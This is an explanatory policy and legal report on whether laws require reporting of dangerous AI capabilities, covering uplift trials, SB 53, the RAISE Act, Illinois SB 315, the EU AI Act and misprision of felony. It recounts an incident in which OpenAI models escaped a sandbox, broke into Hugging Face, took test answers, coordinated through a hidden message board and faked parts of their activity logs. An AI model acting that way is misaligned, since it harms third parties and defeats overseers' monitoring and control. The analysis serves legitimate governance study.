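# Legal duties to report discovered dangerous AI capabilities

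## What a duty to report a discovery consists of

A duty to report requires a person or company that learns a certain fact to tell a named body, usually within a fixed time and with a penalty for failing to do so. Doctors have this duty for some infections, and manufacturers have it for some defective products. Companies that build artificial intelligence now test their models, often before release, for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and some of those tests come back positive. A positive result means that the model has a dangerous capability, which is something it can do that could enable large-scale harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. This raises the question of whether the people who see the result must report it.

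### How a dangerous capability comes to light

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) took their definition of a dual-use capability from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. It covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained unprompted that such definitions are too vague. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is stricter. Among other things, the harm must be severe, the capability must be measurable, and the outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools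 and without frontier AI.

That last condition is why testers talk about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model over what a search engine already offers. Automated question sets are the cheapest test, but as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out, they do not show whether a beginner could draw out the right answers and use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of the model, can prove that the model can give such help. It takes a controlled trial to show that beginners in general would do better with the model than without it.

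Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial at Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their biology participants had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. Some planned an attack with internet search alone, some had the model from the start, and others planned without it, then used it to revise their plan on a second day. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan scored each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The specialists sometimes rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's, yet the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A tester who had read only the transcripts might well have reported a biological danger that the trial did not confirm.

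Smaller trials support weaker conclusions. The developer of a model called Beam compared a pre-launch version with another model, Kimi K3, as an aid to a novice planning to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that there was one large outlier. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which a trial like this cannot establish.

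Still, at least one developer has already made a positive finding. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". According to an outside review by MCNAIR (2026), Anthropic already treats several of its models as having this capability.

Developers do most of this testing in-house. Outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, and often can only question the model and read its answers (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Short, shallow access makes it easier to miss a capability, and also to overstate one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts that most of these errors will underestimate the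 worst case.

A company can therefore know of a capability well before the public can use the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold for critical ability, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI chose to publish these findings. Some models are never released. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release Model 2, which its staff use heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

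### The contractor

An invented case helps to test what each law requires. A frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hires a contractor to test a model some months before its planned release. The contractor tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and finds that it gives untrained people real help with making a biological weapon, beyond what a search engine could give them. Nobody has stolen the model or tried to build a weapon, and the model has only answered the contractor's questions.

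Before starting, the contractor signed a confidentiality agreement with no exception for public safety. The agreement forbids telling anyone outside the company, without written consent, that the model exists, what it can do or what the tests showed. The contractor may speak freely to the developer's staff. Must the contractor, or the developer once it knows, tell anyone else?

Most of this is plausible. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ordinary legal safeguards for outside testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where vendors' workers rate and probe its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access without those filters. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly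 concerning misuse.

### Capability, incident and violation

A capability is what a model can do, an incident is something that happened, and a violation is a breach of a rule. The contractor has found only a capability. By contrast, The Next Web reported that in spring 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. That was an incident, and presumably also a violation of their terms, but it did not change what Mythos Preview could do in biology. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was also an incident.

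In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) describe the stages from hazard to harm. A hazard is a dangerous condition inside a system. It becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world, and a situation can lead to a near miss (an event that could have caused harm) or a harm event. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents. The contractor's finding is a hazard, whereas mandatory reporting in the nine American industries they studied, from nuclear power to healthcare, generally begins at serious harm.

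An inspector can check afterwards whether a company reported a death or a break-in, because these leave traces. But a dangerous capability may leave no trace except a test result, which exists only if somebody ran the test.

Even duties to report incidents are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found that no provider outside the European Union currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

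### The common-law starting point

Where no statute applies, English and American courts start from the rule that people have no general duty to protect strangers, and so no duty to disclose a danger they did not create. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a digest of case law that US courts often follow, illustrates the rule with a bystander who sees a blind man about to step in front of a car. The bystander has no duty to warn the man, even though a word would stop him.

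The rule has three main exceptions. Some relationships create a duty to protect or warn, such as the one between a carrier and its passengers. Someone who creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. A statute can also impose a duty.

The contractor did not build the model and has no special relationship with the strangers a weapon might one day hurt. The developer did build it, so the second exception is more likely to apply. But the developer could exercise reasonable care by locking the model down instead of telling the government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI took a similar step when it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Negligence law also does not normally award damages before somebody has suffered harm, so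 a duty to report would have to come from statute.

Contract law gives the contractor a reason to stay silent, because the developer can sue if the contractor reports the discovery, but no one has a claim if the contractor says nothing. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement on grounds of public policy, but the contractor would find that out only after reporting.

### Eight questions about any duty to report

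Statutes that impose such duties differ a great deal, and eight questions bring out the differences.

1. Who must report? The finder, meaning whoever discovers the capability, may be a developer, an employee, a contractor, an outside researcher or a customer. The EU's AI rules put the duty on the model's provider. The Japanese and Brazilian duties in the *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* survey bind only public bodies, which report to other public bodies.

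2. What must they report? Companies exploit gaps in the wording. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on notifying data breaches, and companies then kept quiet even when thieves had taken the encryption key as well, as Wei and Heim recount.

3. On what knowledge? The fact and the state of knowledge together make up the trigger. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days, and a statute could attach to either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns military AI, identifies a trap here: if the duty starts with an organisation's own formal finding, the organisation can decline to make one. Its remedy is to tie the duty to the authorisation of a deployment. For AI companies that would have to include internal use, or a model like Model 2 would escape.

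4. How fast? The clock may start at first suspicion or at confirmation. For severe incidents Wei and Heim suggest a prompt first report that the company can amend as it investigates.

5. To whom? The recipient might be a regulator, the police, a security agency or a body with no power to punish. American aviation's voluntary system sends reports to the space agency NASA, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines.

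6. With what penalty for silence? South Korea's 2026 guidelines for financial companies call for immediate reports of AI incidents that threaten the wider system, and attach no consequence to ignoring them.

7. With what protection for the person who reports? Dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of confidence are the obvious fears. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be likelier to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

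8. What may the recipient do with the report? It might publish it, share it with other agencies or prosecute on the strength of it. A use restriction bars the recipient from turning the report against whoever made it. The US aviation regulator accepts one, with exceptions, for reports to NASA's system.

### Reasons for and against a duty

The first argument for a duty is that companies know things governments do not. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed, and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities as well as incidents. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, raise the same problem for models that companies use only internally, because policymakers cannot judge risks they cannot see. Voluntary announcements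 like OpenAI's provide some of this information, but only while companies choose to make them.

Defenders also need time, which O'Brien and colleagues say they have only while hostile actors do not know of the capability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. During that time, a government could press DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening, or use a model's hacking skill to find and patch weak points in power grids. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes starting earlier, with developers sharing information about the component skills that lead to a dangerous capability as soon as they notice them. The value of the extra time varies by field. Engineers can often patch software quickly, but vaccines take far longer, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that some capabilities have no defensive use.

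One argument against a duty to report is that it can create information hazards, which are risks that arise because true information spreads. A report that a certain model helps with a certain pathogen shows a hostile reader which model to steal and what to ask it, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Software researchers reduce a similar risk through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell those who can fix a flaw and delay publication. But having no reporting channel is also dangerous, because finders without a trusted place to report may go public, as O'Brien and colleagues note.

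A duty to report could also lead to less testing. Much outside testing is voluntary, and a company that must report whatever it finds can reduce its legal exposure by testing less thoroughly or writing less down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms keep sparser records when they fear litigation over incident reports. A duty to test would partly address this, but someone would have to specify which tests to run and how thorough they must be.

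The volume of reports is another problem, because companies that fear punishment for silence will report anything arguable. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, as a system already struggling with the reports it gets. Uncertain tests would make this worse. If companies had to report every alarming transcript, officials would receive many like those in the Amazon study, where expert-grade instructions did not always lead beginners to make better plans. But a duty to report only finished trials might mean that officials hear about a capability after the model's release.

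## AI incident laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain AI incidents, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. These are the closest existing rules to a duty to report a dangerous capability. But the state reporting deadlines all start with an incident, so a company could learn that its model helps people make weapons and have no incident to report. The EU also has a duty triggered by a model's general capability, rather than by the harm it could do.

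### What the three state laws cover

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

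Under all three state laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to, so a start-up that trains such a model on borrowed money and has little revenue would not face these fines.

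The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
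4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

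The contractor's discovery fits this definition of a risk fairly well, but it is not an incident, because the risk has not materialised and the model has not deceived anybody. California's legislators seem to have had such discoveries in mind, since they wrote in their findings that incident reports help the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. However, the reporting section creates no duty to report a capability. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding and also created no such duty.

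The states differ more on procedure:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
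| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower clauses | Yes, for some employees | None | Yes, for some employees |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the report goes to a suitable police or public safety authority.

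New York's duty to report applies once a company knows enough to believe that an incident took place, which avoids the problem of tying the duty to the company's own formal finding. California's term "discovering" is less clear. A court might date discovery from when an engineer saw the event, when managers heard of it, or when somebody first understood what it meant.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, but the recipients may share them with other parts of government. None of the laws restricts how the reports may be used. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue the developer under the Act. This gives a company some reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly, though the fines are small. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10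 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### Reports that do not depend on an incident

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must do this every three months unless they notify Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have copied this duty, but New York must agree to any different schedule.

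This is the main way a state could learn about a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, but it has two weaknesses. The developer summarises its own assessment, and the assessment must concern internal use. A test of what the public could do with a model might not qualify, even if the same result suggested a danger from a rogue employee or a stolen copy.

The summaries may also not reach the federal government. California and Illinois list incident reports, but not these summaries, among the documents that officials may send to it. New York lets its office share both. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise limits of this kind because state agencies often lack the expertise and authority to act on a national security problem.

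When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the contractor's test was part of such an assessment, the report should include the finding in some form, although the developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. Letting an outsider evaluate a model does not count as deploying it, so the contractor's access does not trigger this duty early.

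SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew of the contractor's result and publicly called the model harmless could violate this rule, but staying silent before release would not.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off safeguards that normally limit such behaviour and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took test solutions from its database, without any human directing them to do so. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never intended to release.

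Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the models' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

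OpenAI's fuller account came out on 26 August, alongside an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. It also said that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess the company's safeguards or response. A voluntary disclosure can be quick and detailed, as OpenAI's was, and still omit what a regulator would most want to know.

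### Did SB 53 require a report?

Only SB 53 was in force at the time. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. They wrote in July, before the fuller accounts appeared, and some later evidence weakens their case.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or might simply have used every means available without hiding anything. Mission Local reported that METR later found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs seems clearly deceptive, but the deception must also be used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models got past many of those controls by exploiting software flaws, so OpenAI could argue that they broke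 in and that any deception was incidental. Whether the deception meets the requirement would depend on what the agents falsified and whether OpenAI relied on those records to monitor them.

Sources disagree about whether SB 53's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably does not apply, and the wording supports their reading. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. In its August account, OpenAI also traced the first unauthorised messages to a training run in May, which was not an evaluation.

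A material increase in catastrophic risk is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible misconduct more serious, and that a breach with no injuries is far less severe than mass death or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as two routes to catastrophe, and this breach involved both. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that the capabilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

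Much depends on the baseline for comparing risk, which SB 53 does not specify. The breach surely raised the risk above what OpenAI had believed in June, but it may have shown nothing new about this model compared with others of similar ability. On the August evidence, a court could well find that the models had used deception outside the excluded kind of evaluation and still side with OpenAI on risk.

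Cal OES, the state agency that receives the reports, agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. An agency spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before the August reports came out, and his view does not bind a court. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack.

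Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar events. None of these breakouts triggered SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED noted that other developers may have had similar events without disclosing them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

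If OpenAI had been required to report the incident, it would have had 15 days from discovery. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public. The report could have been very short. Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether internal use was involved. According to Arnold and Llerena, such a report would omit details such as how secure the test environment was, what incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

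### Proposals to widen the state laws

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Their suggestions include unexpected events, safety or security failures, and information that points to advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. The last category would probably cover the contractor's discovery. They argue that the present definition is backwards because a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, when the purpose of a report is to help officials find out about such things.

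One proposal aims to keep a duty to report from discouraging testing. It would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and accept periodic reports for events that need no emergency response. For urgent events, companies could send a brief notice first and the details later.

New York might be able to adopt a rule on reporting capability findings without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them, so widening that definition would almost certainly require legislation.

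OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has also asked California to go further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could form a "moat" around established firms, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection is weaker against a duty to send the state a test result that a company already has, because that would cost far less than constant monitoring.

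In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks remain uncertain. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape the system for years.

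So far, the state laws rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. California and New York do not require independent audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, but they will mainly examine whether a developer follows its framework and publishes what it should. An auditor might notice that a troubling result was missing from the company's risk assessment.

### The European Union's two duties

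Article 51 of the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the two-week period can start before training ends. The provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

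The Article 52 duty to report a capability is unusual because it applies before anyone has suffered harm. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a very capable model exists or soon will. The provider does not have to state whether the model can help a beginner make a weapon. The contractor's client would probably have sent its notice before the contractor began work, and Article 52 does not require another when a tester finds something alarming.

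Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. This is a direct duty to test, whereas the American laws mostly hold large developers to tests they choose themselves. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

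The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show that they comply, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
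| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused to.

The five-day deadline raises the question of what counts as a serious incident. Article 3 of the Act defines one by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cybersecurity breaches. On a narrow reading, a breach counts only if it leads to one of those harms. A company that has not signed the Code could insist on this reading, since a voluntary code cannot amend the Act. A broader reading,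 which the Code adopts, treats a serious breach as reportable in itself. The Act gives this reading some support, because it counts incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". Neither reading covers a capability that has harmed nobody.

Another difficulty is that Article 3 refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 regulates the models inside such systems. One model may run inside thousands of products built by other companies, so its provider may learn of a harm late or be unable to tell whether the model or the product caused it.

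If a serious breach is enough to require a report under the Code, OpenAI's five days from 20 July would have ended on 25 July. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which might cover the research model that did most of the damage. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol would be weaker if it was already on the European market. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name the AI Office.

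The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI found its models' activity. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company risks a much larger fine for failing to report in the EU than in California.

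The Code also requires something close to a capability report. By the time a signatory places a covered model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks and the evaluations used to assess them. Signatories must consider biological weapons among those risks, so the contractor's result belongs in the report. Arnold and Llerena add that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign governments under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn of an American model's risks from the Commission.

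### The First Amendment objection

In the United States, a duty to report must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are often strict with laws that compel speech on a particular subject, but they are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own products or services. The more lenient standard comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*.

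Opponents of AI reporting laws can point to two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report to the state on how they define and handle hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court saw both requirements as compelling companies to give opinions on contested subjects. An AI developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested and that SB 53 makes developers adopt the state's view of their products. The Trump administration has also raised First Amendment concerns, in a December 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may unconstitutionally compel disclosures.

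Defenders can reply that governments have long required companies to report product defects, workplace injuries and chemical spills, and that courts do not normally treat such reports as forced expressions of opinion. Both Californian cases concerned judgments about what other people may lawfully say or see online, but whether a model broke into another company's servers is a question of fact. The state laws also keep incident reports out of public records, so a developer does not have to publicize a message it rejects. But confidentiality may not be enough by itself, since companies in *NetChoice* would also have submitted their assessments to the state in confidence.

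The reply is strongest for reports that state only facts, such as the date of an incident and a description of what the model did. An explanation of why the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk is closer to opinion, as are some of the risk assessments that large developers must summarise. A duty to report capabilities would be safer if it covered the result of a specified test, such as an uplift trial, and left officials to judge the danger. However, reports would then be delayed until the trials were finished.

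### What the contractor must do

The contractor has none of these duties, because the American laws bind the company that trains the model and the EU's rules bind its provider. All three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a capability is not such an incident, and officials may choose not to review these reports. SB 53's whistleblower clauses do not help the contractor much either. They protect certain employees, and amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

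The obvious step is to tell the developer, which the confidentiality agreement allows and outside testers already do. On 3 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes exceeded the permitted scope of a routine cyber test. Two of the 19 events it had identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in testing has no incident to report in California, New York, Illinois or the EU. If the test bears on internal use, the developer may have to mention the result in its next summary to a state. When it releases the model, it should account for the result in its published assessments and its report to the AI Office. If it decides that the model is too dangerous to release and stops using it, it may never have to tell any of these authorities about the result.

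## Misprision of felony and harbouring: when silence about a crime is punished

The AI incident laws bind companies, but criminal law also applies to individuals, and a few offences come close to punishing people for keeping quiet. The main American one is misprision of felony, which is concealing a serious crime that you know someone else has committed. Harbouring offences punish people who shelter someone the authorities are looking for. Neither kind of offence applies to the contractor, who has not found a crime or a criminal, but a small change in the facts could change that. The United Kingdom also has a terrorism offence that punishes people for silence alone.

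### What prosecutors must prove

Misprision dates from before professional police forces, when English people who discovered a felony had to raise the "hue and cry". Congress made it a federal crime in 1790, and the current version, section 4 of Title 18 of the US Code, is much the same. It carries up to three years in prison. Judge Fisher (2017), in *United States v. Olson*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California), listed what the prosecution must prove:

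1. Someone else committed and completed a federal felony.
2. The accused had full knowledge of it.
3. The accused did not notify the authorities.
4. The accused took active steps to conceal it.

A felony can be complete before anyone is hurt. For example, attempting to make a biological weapon is a federal felony, so a person who followed a model's instructions and began acquiring a pathogen for that purpose might already have committed a felony. The model's ability to give those instructions is not a felony.

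The fourth element is why silence alone is not enough. Section 4 punishes someone who "conceals and does not" report, and courts require both concealment and failure to report. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, revised in March 2026 according to the court's website, includes the sentence "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime."

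A small act of concealment can be enough for a misprision conviction, as Karen Olson's case shows. She was the informal partner of a man with a federal grant for a milk-processing plant. A second grant-holder, who shared the site, told her he had leased old equipment instead of buying new. Olson still filed a final report that listed a $35,000 cleaning system and a $50,000 cooling system as purchases. She later learned that he had been taking grant money through false invoices, and told an assistant she could send him to jail. A jury convicted her of misprision, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict.

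Olson did win a point of law. The court held that the accused must know not only the facts of the crime but also that it is a felony, meaning that it carries more than a year in prison. Goldsmith (2017), in *9th Circ. Raises The Bar On Misprision Of A Felony*, wrote that apparently no other court had considered such a requirement since 1790. Fisher declined to also require knowledge that the felony was federal. The model instruction does require it, even though it cites *Olson* as authority.

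Knowledge of the penalty matters less for AI staff with weapons crimes than with other crimes. Anyone who sees a customer making a pathogen for an attack will realise that the penalty exceeds a year, but an engineer who notices an unlicensed export or an odd login might not.

Prosecutors rarely use the offence. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court data, counted one prosecution and two convictions in October 2025. Fisher called the offence "little used and much maligned", and noted that American commentators have urged Congress to repeal it, arguing that modern police forces have made it unnecessary.

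### The Uber cover-up

The closest precedent for an AI company is the prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer. In October 2016 hackers used stolen keys to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's data security after a similar breach in 2014. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had taken data.

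A jury convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and he received three years' probation. On appeal he argued that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no longer a felony to report. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, rejected this because the law on computer intrusion tests permission at the moment of access. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively and make a criminal of a researcher who had permission at the time. Sullivan also could not plausibly claim that he did not know the hack was a felony, because he had been a federal prosecutor and had once signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that stated the maximum sentence of five years.

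Sullivan then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court about the obstruction charge alone. The Court refused to hear his petition (*Order List*, 29 June 2026), so both convictions stand.

The obstruction conviction may matter more to AI companies, because obstruction does not require an underlying felony. The prosecution had to prove that an agency had a proceeding under way, that Sullivan knew about it and that he corruptly tried to impede it. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown did not decide whether the conviction required a personal duty, because Uber admitted that it had a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused the company to breach it.

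Suppose a federal agency is investigating whether a developer misled the public about its model's safety. The agency demands all relevant test results, and a manager deliberately leaves out the contractor's. The manager could be guilty of obstruction even though the result reveals no crime. Without an investigation, the manager could have kept the same result private.

### What would change the contractor's position

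If the contractor instead learned that a colleague had used the helpful-only model to start making a weapon, there would be a felony to conceal. The contractor would still not commit misprision by doing nothing, but could commit it by deleting the colleague's transcripts or giving investigators a false account of them.

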